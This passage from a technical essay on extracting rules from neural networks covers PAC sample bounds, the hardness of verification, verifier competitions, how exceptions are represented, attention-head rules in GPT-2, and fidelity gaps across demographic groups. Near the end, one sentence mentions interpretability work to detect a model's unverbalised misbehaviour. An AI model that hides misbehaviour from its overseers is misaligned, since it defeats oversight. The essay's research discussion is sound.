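| 10 | 414 | 88% | 426 | 481 |
| 18 | 479 | 165% | 494 | 546 |

An upper limit of 165 percent guarantees nothing about the true risk, though that risk may still be low. The printed sizes are large enough when there are at most five errors or the tree has three tests. For larger trees with 10 or 15 errors, they are too small by at most 15 examples, so the mistake matters more for the theorem than for the experiment.

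In a longer version of the paper, Ozaki and colleagues restored the coefficient and obtained samples of 124 to 546 examples, all large enough by the exact calculation. But the new proof still has gaps. It assumes that ε^j is never more than ε, which is false when j is 0, and it replaces m by a smaller number where doing so understates the requirement.

### What an error of 20 percent permits

Nurses account for 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5 percent. Suppose a model preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for everyone else. A tree that always predicts "he" would be wrong 12.5 percent of the time. This is within the permitted 20 percent, so the tree would satisfy the guarantee while omitting the only association of interest.

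TREPAC would almost never return this tree when no errors are allowed. A sample of 132 sentences contains 16 or 17 nurses on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 45 million. But someone who knows only that the tree has a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.2 can't rule it out. Lowering ε to 0.12 would rule it out, and requires 221 examples for three-test trees.

The sample itself can miss narrower associations. If a model made an exception only for nurses from one of the nine places, it would affect five sentences. A sample of 132 has a 16 percent chance of missing all five, and a tree without the exception would then match the model on every sampled sentence. To guarantee that no sentence is wrong, ε must be below 1/360, which requires more than 9,500 examples.

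That is more examples than the 360 sentences that exist. Even at ε = 0.2, five of the 16 printed sample sizes are larger than 360, although Ozaki and colleagues chose the settings to keep the samples small compared with the total. Because of repeats, a random sample of 479 covers only about 265 different sentences. Querying each sentence once would be faster and would give the exact fidelity, with no ε or δ.

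In the longer version of their paper, Ozaki and colleagues checked all 360 sentences. For trees with up to ten tests and samples of 409, the average error was 0.9 percent for BERT-large, 2.7 percent for RoBERTa-large, 4.0 percent for BERT-base and 5.6 percent for RoBERTa-base. These results are much better than the guarantee required. They are also better evidence for the method than the printed paper's observation that errors on the training samples stayed below 20 percent, because the guarantee concerns inputs outside the sample.

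PAC bounds are more useful when there are too many inputs to list. Even then, it is often easier to extract a tree by any method and test it on a fresh random sample. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates a tree's agreement with a model this way, as the share of random samples on which the tree predicts the model's output. Because the tree is already fixed, the bound does not depend on how many other trees were possible. Eleven fresh examples without a disagreement are enough for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, since 0.8¹¹ is below 0.1. Estimating the fidelity to within 5 percentage points with 90 percent confidence takes about 600 examples by the standard bound.

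### Proving a rule for every input

A network that accepts any real number has infinitely many possible inputs, so testing a sample of them cannot establish that a rule has no exceptions. Ruling out exceptions requires a proof, and Wurm showed that checking whether a given rule applies to a given ReLU network is co-NP-complete.

It is easy to confirm that a rule is false given a counterexample, but finding one, or establishing that none exists, can be extremely hard. All known methods that always give an answer can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A method that was always fast would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems, in logic, scheduling and other fields, that researchers have failed to solve quickly for decades.

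Wurm's proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Wurm builds a network with one input for each variable, whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs correspond to a solution. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is true of the network exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A method that could always check such rules quickly could therefore be used to solve all such puzzles quickly.

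The difficulty of checking depends more on the number of inputs than on depth. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking is co-NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that for such shallow networks the time grows only polynomially with the number of units if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed. Like exact rule extraction, its method works through the regions of input space in which the same units are active. With 100 hidden units and two inputs there are at most 5,051 regions, which a computer can check one by one, but with 20 inputs there can be more than 5 × 10²⁰.

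Agreement is even harder to prove for transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input to a transformer encoder, the kind of transformer BERT uses, leads to a given output. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. If the encoder calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, an algorithm exists, but the problem can still be harder than checking a ReLU network. One can still check a finite list of inputs, such as the 360 sentences.

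Wurm also asks how hard it is to check whether a rule set is consistent (some network could obey it) and exhaustive (it never leaves more than one output open). If an extracted rule set is inconsistent, at least one rule must be wrong, and one can detect this without running the network. But consistency is easy to achieve, because some ReLU network can nearly always obey all the rules, whatever they predict, as long as there is a gap between the conditions of each pair of rules, so that no input comes close to meeting both.

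Checking whether a rule set is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is co-NP-hard for ordinary if-then rules and for M-of-N rules. Both checks are trivial for rules such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal". A network that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every rule of this kind, so these rules are always consistent and never exhaustive.

### What verification tools manage

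Co-NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Programs called verifiers usually start by calculating bounds on the output over the whole region that a rule covers. For example, a small network might compute y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the rule might be "if x is between −1 and 1, y is at most 1". Each term is between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The verifier then splits the region at zero. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so y is at most 1, which proves the rule.

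A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem until it has an answer, which can take exponential time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that incomplete verifiers avoid this by using approximate bounds, but may not reach an answer.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well 13 tools did on time-limited tasks of the same form as rules. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94 percent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108.

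These results are impressive, but the tasks on larger networks tend to cover very small regions:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision warnings) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten safety properties |
| SafeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
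| MetaRoom (recognising objects in rooms) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | The answer stays the same when the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns very slightly |

An extracted rule such as "if nurse, 'she'" is meant to hold for all values of the other features, so checking it is more like the Cersyve tasks than the MetaRoom ones. The participants also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, so 94 percent is not the chance that a verifier can prove or disprove an arbitrary rule.

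SafeNLP comes closest to language models, but the verified network has only 128 hidden units. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that step. The tools check every point in a box around the numbers for a set of paraphrases, but other ways of saying the same thing may fall outside the box.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require the tools to produce proofs that others can check.

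Gopinath and colleagues' tool, Prophecy, connects rule extraction to a verifier. It picks the rule for a given answer that covers the most training examples and draws a box around those examples. A solver called Marabou then searches the box for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gets a different answer from the network. If Marabou finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region, first by fixing the hidden units at their values for one example, and then by fixing the input. The last attempt always succeeds, because it only confirms the network's answer for that one example. A report that Prophecy has proved a rule therefore means little without the size of the region, which may be a single image.

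## How extracted rules treat exceptions

When a verifier finds an input that breaks a rule, one can shrink the region the rule covers, as Prophecy does, or keep the rule and record the exception. An exception is a set of inputs that meet the rule's conditions but get a different output from the network. A rule with exceptions is strictly false, but adding "unless" and a description of the exceptions makes it true.

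Exceptions are easy to confuse with weak associations. Suppose a lending network scores 1,000 applicants with a steady income. Five of them went bankrupt in the past year and get an approval probability of 0.03. Among the others, home owners get 0.91 and everyone else gets 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, bankruptcy is an exception to the rule "if steady income, approve", while home ownership is a weak association that changes no decisions. Bankruptcy greatly lowers the probability for those five, but it lowers the average across all 1,000 applicants by less than half a percentage point, so a method that looks for large average effects can miss it.

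Noise is error or randomness in the training data. If a clerk recorded one of two identical applicants as approved and the other as refused, the network can't reproduce the difference, because it gives identical inputs the same output. But if a clerk wrongly refused an unusual applicant, the network can memorise the mistake and refuse similar people too. A rule set meant to describe the network should include this exception, even though it comes from a mistake. To find out whether an odd answer is part of a wider pattern, one can generate similar inputs and run the network on them.

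### Regular and irregular verbs

The past tense of English verbs is the classic example of a rule with exceptions. Most verbs add -ed. Some irregular verbs follow no pattern, such as "go", which becomes "went". Others belong to small families that change in the same way, such as "sing" and "ring", which become "sang" and "rang".

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a network to produce the sounds of a verb's past tense from those of its stem. Training adjusted only the connections between the units representing the stem and those representing the past tense, so the same weights had to produce both "walked" and "went". They began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network learned many verbs of both kinds. After this addition, it also began adding -ed to irregular verbs it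 had previously got right, a mistake young children make too.

Rumelhart and McClelland took this as evidence that a rule may be a convenient description of what speakers do, with no counterpart in the mind. Pinker and Prince (1988) disagreed. They proposed what *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) calls a dual-route theory, in which speakers form regular past tenses by a rule and recall irregular ones from memory. They attributed the network's childlike mistakes to the sudden change in its training verbs. They also pointed to errors that no speaker would make, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". According to *How do we get there?* (2022), they expected such failures to persist in any neural network.

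That prediction has not held up. Kirov and Cotterell trained a more modern network for *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), and it was almost perfect on unseen regular verbs. It got only 28.6 percent of unseen irregular verbs right, but a low score is reasonable here because irregular verbs are predictable only if they belong to families of similar verbs. Nothing about "go" suggests "went", so a network or a person who has never met the word should produce "goed".

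However, the newer network did not settle the dispute about people. *Are we there yet?* (2019) describes the network as still poor at capturing fine differences between individual verbs. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear which side had won, although the idea that language learning depends on statistical patterns had spread widely.

The dispute has limited bearing on rule extraction, because the rule "add -ed unless the verb is on this list" can describe the outputs of a system with two routes and those of a network with a single set of weights equally well. The rule is therefore not evidence that the network stores its exceptions separately. The list also omits whatever the network learned about families of verbs. If the network would turn an invented verb such as "spling" into "splang", a list of real verbs can't predict that.

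### Why extraction drops rare patterns

An extraction method that rewards both fidelity and brevity might give each rule set the score

fidelity − λ × number of rules,

where λ is the penalty for each rule. If an exception covers 0.5 percent of inputs, a rule that describes it perfectly can raise fidelity by at most 0.5 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point per rule, adding that rule lowers the score by at least half a point, so the method leaves it out. This is true however large the exception's effect is on the people it concerns.

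The errors add up because the method evaluates each exception separately. If a network has 20 exceptions that each cover a different 0.5 percent of inputs, none covers enough inputs to justify a rule, and the resulting rule set is wrong for 10 percent of inputs.

Methods without an explicit penalty usually have a limit with a similar effect, such as the 95 percent agreement at which TREPAN closes a branch. Other exceptions are missing from the data the method uses, because a random sample can include no cases from a rare group.

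Whether an exception counts as rare depends on the inputs. In a dictionary, each verb appears once and regular verbs far outnumber irregular ones, so the rule "add -ed" has high fidelity and the exception "went" barely affects it. In ordinary text, many of the most common verbs are irregular, including "be", "have", "do", "say" and "go", so an extraction method that learned from such text would probably keep "went" and drop rarer exceptions such as "smote".

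One remedy is to give some mistakes more weight. If each mistake about a bankrupt applicant counts ten times, and bankrupt applicants make up 0.5 percent of inputs, a rule for them can add almost 5 points to the weighted fidelity, which more than offsets a penalty of 1 point. But this only works if someone already suspects that bankrupt applicants are an exception.

### Three ways to write an exception

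Suppose a lending network approves applicants with a steady income but refuses them if they recently went bankrupt, unless they have a guarantor. It refuses everyone without a steady income. Three rule sets describe it exactly:

| Form | Rule set | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Longer conditions | If steady income and no bankruptcy, approve. If steady income and guarantor, approve. Otherwise refuse. | 4 |
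| Ordered rule list | If bankruptcy and no guarantor, refuse. Else if steady income, approve. Else refuse. | 3 |
| Default rule | If steady income, approve, unless there is a bankruptcy (unless there is a guarantor). Otherwise refuse. | 3 |

Each approval rule in the first form is true by itself, so a reader can take one out and check it. But this form can grow very quickly. Suppose the network had five exceptions, each with two conditions, such as "bankruptcy and no guarantor", and all ten conditions concerned different features. To escape an exception, an applicant must fail at least one of its two conditions, and each approval rule has to name which. That gives 2⁵ = 32 approval rules with six conditions each. An ordered list needs only five rules for the exceptions and one for the steady income. (Listing the reasons for refusal and approving everyone else would also be short here, but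 not if the exceptions had many complicated exceptions of their own.)

The ordered list is compact, but each line after the first is meant to apply only when no earlier line does. Read alone, "If steady income, approve" is false of a bankrupt applicant without a guarantor, because an earlier line already covers that case. To use the last line in a list of 50, a reader must first check that none of the other 49 applies.

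A default rule lists its exceptions and holds unless one of them applies. Adding an exception can also repair a rule that is almost right, such as the M-of-N rule that misses one case of the four-input unit. Horn rules have neither "unless" nor "not", so they can express an exception only when its absence is itself a feature, such as "no bankruptcy".

"Unless" also behaves differently from "and not" when information is missing. A default rule assumes that no exception applies until there is evidence of one. If a credit file doesn't mention bankruptcy, the default rule approves the applicant. Under a strict reading of "if steady income and no bankruptcy", someone would first have to confirm there was no bankruptcy. The difference disappears if the network receives the same number for "no" and "unknown", as many networks do.

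FOLD, an algorithm presented in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), learns default rules from examples. On the lending network, a later version of it would proceed roughly like this:

1. Look for conditions that cover many approved applicants and few refused ones. The best is "steady income".
2. Some refused applicants also have a steady income. Swap the roles of the two groups and look for conditions that cover these refusals. The best is "bankruptcy".
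3. Some approved applicants also went bankrupt. Swap the roles again, and find "guarantor".
4. Stop, because the rule no longer covers any applicant wrongly.

### Default rules for images

The rule mentioned earlier, which labels a room a bedroom if it has a bed and a pillow but no sink, comes from *NeSyFOLD*, which applies this later version of FOLD to image networks. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024) trained VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, to recognise scenes or traffic signs, then extracted rules from it.

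The last image-processing layer of such a network contains several hundred kernels, each of which detects a pattern anywhere in the picture. NeSyFOLD measures how strongly each kernel responds to each training image and records the response as 1 ("on") if it is above a cut-off and 0 ("off") otherwise. The cut-off is 0.6 times the kernel's average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the response varies between images. For a kernel with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the cut-off is 8.8, so responses of 9 and 30 are both recorded as 1. The rule learner uses the resulting table of ones and zeros.

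One example rule from Padalkar and colleagues labels an image a bathroom if it has a bathtub and no bed, and exception 1 does not apply. A separate rule defines exception 1. They replaced all the later layers of the network with these rules and measured how often the answers stayed the same. They also tried first retraining the network with Elite BackProp, a method that makes each class depend on only a few kernels.

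| Images to sort | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions | Fidelity with retraining | Conditions with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 94% | 26 | 92% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 83% | 60 | 82% | 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
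| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

The rules for two or three scenes are short and fairly faithful. Rules for ten kinds of room disagree with the network on more than half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues blame the conversion to "on" and "off", which loses more information as the number of classes grows. If they are right, a rule language that allows exceptions can't recover the information the thresholds have already discarded.

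Retraining shortens the rules by half to three-quarters and hardly affects fidelity on most of the tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* correctly presents retraining as a way to prevent unwieldy rule sets, but the shorter rules describe the retrained network, not the original.

Padalkar and colleagues compare their method, NeSyFOLD, with ERIC, an earlier one that produces longer rules without this kind of exception. They report an average fidelity of 78 percent for NeSyFOLD without retraining and 70 percent for ERIC. But ERIC's average leaves out the two road tasks, where its fidelity was unavailable and NeSyFOLD did well. On the five tasks that both averages cover, NeSyFOLD averages 73 percent and ERIC 70 percent. NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter, with 120 conditions on average compared with 211 for ERIC.

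Two choices probably removed exceptions. The rule learner has a setting called "tail", the smallest number of training images that a rule may cover. If the tail is 50, an exception that covers 40 images can't have a rule. For the ten rooms, Padalkar and colleagues also extracted the rules from only the 10 percent of images in each class that the network classified most confidently. Unusual images are the most likely to be exceptions, and few of them would have passed this filter.

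The names of the exceptions are also uncertain. NeSyFOLD names a kernel by comparing its strongest responses with images in which people have marked every object. A kernel may respond to more than one kind of object, so its label can be something like "cabinets and door". The researchers checked the names on images that the rules classified correctly, by looking at whether a kernel that was on had picked out something in its label. A condition such as "no sink" requires a kernel to be off, so this check provides little evidence about whether "sink" is the right name for it. The researchers also didn't test the rules with the exceptions removed, which would have shown how much the exceptions contribute to fidelity.

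### Rules about typical cases

Some logicians instead restrict a rule to typical cases, which avoids having to list the exceptions. They write **T**(C) ⊑ D for "typical Cs are Ds". *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) describes how to interpret such statements for a trained network, using a fixed set of inputs. *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (2020) defines typicality for ordinary layered networks. The more strongly an input activates the output unit for C, the more typical a C it is. The statement holds if the most typical Cs are all Ds.

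Suppose a network scores a photograph of a robin 0.99 for "bird" and 0.97 for "flies". It scores a photograph of a penguin 0.80 for "bird", 0.96 for "penguin" and 0.03 for "flies". With these two inputs, "typical birds fly" and "typical penguins don't fly" are both true. The strict versions, "all birds fly" and "no penguins fly", contradict each other because penguins are birds.

A statement about "typical" inputs can be true even when most inputs are exceptions. If the set contained one robin and 99 such penguins, "typical birds fly" would still be true. When all scores differ, a single input decides whether the statement is true, which is a fragile basis for a general claim. The statement also warns that there may be exceptions without identifying them, so an applicant told that the network approves typical people with a steady income still doesn't know whether she is typical.

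### Rules for attention heads in GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues found exceptions in the signals described earlier from the language model GPT-2 small. These signals come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. For each word, a head divides its attention among that word and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 100 percent, then adds up their contributions, weighted by those shares.

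Each head's output mixes many signals. To separate them, Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each head, a second network that rewrites the output as a sum of a few out of 2,048 possible signals. They then calculated two numbers from the model's weights. The attention score measures how strongly one word draws attention to an earlier one, and the value score measures how much that earlier word strengthens or weakens a given signal. The scores combine into three kinds of rule:

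- A skip-gram rule turns a signal on when one word follows another, with any words in between. For one signal in the first layer, the pair is "If" and "then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132.
- An absence rule suppresses a signal when a certain word appears. Friedman and colleagues call such a word a distractor.
- A counting rule depends on how often a word appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

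Any of 24,576 input signals could pair with any other, giving about 604 million possible pairs for each output signal. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 earlier-word signals with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 current-word signals that attend to it most. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by their effect on the output signal in a small set of examples. Ranking by effect found more of the passages where a signal was on, with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms.

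The roughly 100 rules that describe most signals well are all skip-gram rules. In later layers, the fit is worse and the signals need more rules. Each input signal in the first layer corresponds to a word or piece of a word, but inputs to later layers combine several words, so the rules become longer chains. The feed-forward layers between the attention layers also alter the signals.

An absence rule works like the word "unless". For example, one first-layer signal is on at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" has appeared. The value scores, 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", are real, but the attention shares used here are invented. Suppose that "://" normally gets 75 percent of the attention and that words other than these two contribute nothing. The signal is then 0.75 × 0.119 = 0.089. If "twitter" gets two-thirds of the attention and "://" gets only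 25 percent, the signal falls to about 0.025. Over 90 percent of this drop occurs because "://" loses attention, and the rest comes from the negative score of "twitter".

Friedman and colleagues added up to four copies of a distractor to the start of passages that turn a first-layer signal on, and confirmed that the signal got weaker as they added more. In natural text, between 5 and 25 percent of the passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain a distractor, and the signal is weaker on average in these passages.

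It is less clear how many signals have a distractor. The paper's abstract puts the share in the first layer at over a quarter, its introduction puts it at over a third, and a later passage says that most skip-gram signals have one. The appendix charts the share by layer and says it grows in higher layers, which could reconcile a low figure for the first layer with a majority overall. But the appendix text gives no number, and it uses a slightly different formula from the main text to select the word pair to examine. All these figures may be too low, because the search examined only one word pair for each signal.

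Counting rules work because the shares of attention must add up to 100 percent. Suppose the start of the text attracts four units of attention and each occurrence of "games" attracts one. One occurrence gets 1/5 of the attention, two get 2/6 and three get 3/7. A signal that requires at least 30 percent therefore turns on at the second occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer signal that tends to be stronger when "games" appears several times, but they identified only a few examples of such rules.

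These exceptions hardly affect the main result about 100 rules, because the test almost completely excludes them. It used only a signal's strongest passages and random passages where the signal was zero. A passage with a distractor is unlikely to be among the strongest. Most random passages with no signal don't match any of the signal's skip-gram rules, so they seldom test whether a rule wrongly predicts a signal. The rules can therefore score well even though they don't account for any distractors. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours finding true cases over avoiding false alarms. The test also leaves out the middle range of signal strengths, where a distractor that only weakens a signal would have its effect.

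### The prospect of describing a whole model

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If each of the 2,048 signals in each head needed 100 rules, the full set would have about 29.5 million rules. The attention heads have about 28.3 million weights, so the rules would be no shorter than what they describe. They would also omit the feed-forward layers, which have about twice as many weights, and nearly all the exceptions. Each rule would at least be readable, and someone investigating one signal would need only the rules for that signal.

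Rules read from weights can also describe exceptions or patterns that never occur, because a large weight can connect two parts of a model that are never active together on real text (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Checking how often distractors appear in real passages, as Friedman and colleagues did, guards against this.

Newer work tries to include more of the model. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) replaces both the attention and the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 with components meant to be readable. It aims to find the signals behind one behaviour at a time, a more modest goal than listing every rule.

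Cammarata is more optimistic in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which estimates that about 90 percent of the units in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, have one main job if the positive and negative sides of each unit are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends heavily on how far one looks into weak activations. Cammarata also examined smaller samples more closely and found that, considering only strong activations, about 97 percent of units were not arbitrary mixtures. If the estimate is right, the conditions in a rule would be easier to name, but one would still have to find out how the units combine and when one unit suppresses another.

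Two leading research teams have turned away from complete descriptions of neural networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable parts. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents. An investigator can make progress on both without a complete set of rules, but may well need the rare exceptions that a short rule set leaves out.

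## Whether rules describe all demographic groups equally well

A rule set can match a network closely overall and still describe it badly for one demographic group. Short rule sets tend to drop patterns that affect few people, and those people may belong mostly to one group. Fidelity within a group is the share of its members for whom the rules and the network give the same answer, and the fidelity gap is the difference in this share between two groups. The group gap is the difference in how often two groups receive a given answer, such as approval. An auditor who reads only the rules sees the rules' group gap, which may differ from the network's.

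### How far the rules' group gap can be wrong

Suppose the rules and the network disagree about a share d₁ of group 1 and a share d₂ of group 2.

1. Some of the disagreements in group 1 are people whom the rules approve and the network refuses. Call their share of the group u₁. The rest are people whom the rules refuse and the network approves, a share v₁. Together, u₁ + v₁ = d₁.
2. The rules' approval rate for group 1 is therefore higher than the network's by u₁ − v₁, which lies between −d₁ and d₁. The same holds for group 2.
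3. The group gap is the approval rate of group 1 minus that of group 2, so the rules' gap exceeds the network's by (u₁ − v₁) − (u₂ − v₂).
4. The two gaps can therefore differ by at most d₁ + d₂.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of the equality in step 3 that also covers probabilities.

Overall fidelity only loosely limits d₁, the rate at which the rules disagree with the network on group 1. If group 1 makes up a share p of all inputs and the overall disagreement rate is e, then e = p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₂, so d₁ can be as large as e/p, or 1 if e/p exceeds 1. With 92 percent fidelity and a minority of 10 percent, e/p is 0.08/0.10, so the rules may misdescribe up to 80 percent of the network's decisions about the minority.

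As a hypothetical example, a network receives 900 applications from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. It approves 450 of the majority's applications and 10 of the minority's. Each rule set in the table gives a different decision from the network for 80 applicants.

| What the rules get wrong | Overall fidelity | Fidelity, minority | Fidelity, majority | Majority's lead in approvals |
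|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the network itself) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40 points |
| Approve 80 more minority applicants | 92% | 20% | 100% | −40 points |
| Approve 40 more from each group | 92% | 60% | 95.6% | 4.4 points |
| Approve 80 more majority applicants | 92% | 100% | 91.1% | 48.9 points |
| Approve 40 more majority applicants and refuse 40 others | 92% | 100% | 91.1% | 40 points |

A reader who knew only the overall fidelity could conclude that the network strongly favours the majority, strongly favours the minority, or treats the two groups almost equally. The last row has the correct group gap because the rules' mistakes cancel out, so a correct gap doesn't show that they are right about individuals.

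Rules with equal fidelity in both groups can still misstate the gap between the groups' approval rates. If the rules disagree with the network on 4 percent of each group, but all the errors are approvals in one group and refusals in the other, the gap shifts by 8 percentage points.

The bound is tighter when fidelity is very high and the groups are large. Lal and Mithal's short rule list for the Adult Income data had a fidelity of 99.2 percent. About a third of the people in that dataset are women, so the list can disagree with the network on at most 2.4 percent of them.

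### Measured fidelity gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity gaps on four datasets common in fairness research. Adult has census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. The other tasks are to predict whether 20,427 law students pass the bar exam, whether 21,139 intensive care patients die (MIMIC), and whether 6,150 defendants reoffend. The researchers compared the two sexes in the income and intensive care data, five racial groups among the law students, and two racial groups among the defendants. None of the models had the protected attribute as an input.

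For each dataset, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, a simpler model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They then fitted four kinds of explanation, but only one, a small decision tree, amounts to a set of rules.

LIME explains one prediction at a time by fitting a weighted sum to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of the input. It is not a rule method, but it had the most striking fidelity gaps between protected groups, ranging from 0.3 to 20.6 percentage points. Fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 21.4 points below average.

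For decision trees, the gaps between groups ranged from 0.1 to 7.4 points. The table gives the results for trees fitted to the neural networks. The third column of figures shows the difference between groups in the tree's average error, counting wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers with opposite signs. By the equality in step 3, this difference is how far off the tree is on the group gap.

| Dataset and groups | Fidelity gap | Worst-served group, points below average | Error in the group gap | Network's own group gap |
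|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| Law students, by race | 7.4 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| Intensive care, by sex | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Defendants, by race | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 21.8 |

The trees describe the network's group gap well on two datasets. For Adult, an error of half a point is small next to a gap of 16 points. For intensive care, the error is about as large as the gap, so the tree could show no difference between the sexes or one twice the true size. The fidelity gap would not have revealed this, because it is smaller for intensive care (2.0 points) than for Adult (3.4 points).

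Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. The test set for the defendants had only about 615 people, and a 2-point gap between groups in a test set that small could easily arise by chance. Balagopalan and colleagues report that many of the gaps are significantly greater than zero over five runs. But they define a gap as an absolute value, which can't be negative, so if they tested these values directly, five runs with any difference at all would pass the test. The 7.4-point gap for law students is harder to dismiss as noise, although the test set of about 2,000 students in five racial groups probably contained very few students from some groups.

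Fidelity is sometimes lower for the larger group. In the defendant data, the tree had lower fidelity for Black defendants, who are the majority. In the Adult data, LIME's fidelity was 20.6 points lower for men than for women. The direction of this gap can be inferred from the average, which lies closer to the larger group's fidelity. The sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average, so it must make up about two-thirds of the data, as men do.

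Differences in how often the network predicts the positive outcome for each group probably explain part of this. The Adult network predicts a high income for about 25 percent of men and 9 percent of women. A rule set that always predicted a low income would agree with it for 75 percent of men and 91 percent of women. That 16-point fidelity gap would equal the gap in the network's high-income predictions, even though the rules treat everyone alike. High agreement for women is easy to reach here and doesn't show that the rules are informative about them. Measures that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, are therefore worth calculating within each group too.

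To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees the network's prediction and an explanation of it. They concluded that unequal explanations could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. I would not put much weight on this number, because it depends on how much a poor explanation affects the officer. They partly assumed this effect and partly took it from a study of people judging beer reviews. In the simulation, for example, a poor explanation lowers the officer's chance of being right from 92.8 to 90 percent when the network is right. They also held average fidelity at 85 percent, so a wider gap in fidelity between men and women mostly moves mistakes from one group to the other.

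### Where the gaps come from

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the causes by simulating 20,000 people and changing one property of the data at a time. It tested only LIME, so its results are indirect evidence about rules. The table gives the largest fidelity gap it found for neural networks under each condition.

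| What they changed | Largest fidelity gap |
|---|---|
| Size of the disadvantaged group in the training data | 1.6 points |
| Leaving out a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 points |
| Training data that lacks part of the disadvantaged group's range | 4.5 points |
| A feature that affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 points |

The disadvantaged group's share of the training data had surprisingly little effect. When the network didn't receive the group as an input, the gap was 0.19 points whether the group made up 5 or 50 percent of the data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a medical study that seems to conflict with this result. In that study, LIME and another method, SHAP, had lower fidelity for minority patients, which the study attributed to their underrepresentation in the training data. But 5 percent of the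 simulated training data is 700 people, which is plenty for a model with two or three features. Real patients have many more features, and a minority may include very different kinds of patient.

The gap of 27.6 points arose when a feature had a different effect in each group and the network didn't receive the group as an input. With the group as an input, the gap was 5.9 points. The simulated features nearly reveal which group a person belongs to, so the network could probably infer the group and treat the groups differently even without that input. A single weighted sum can't represent this difference. A decision tree is more likely to capture it because it can branch, but if no single feature separates the groups, it may need many branches, and a short tree would miss the difference too.

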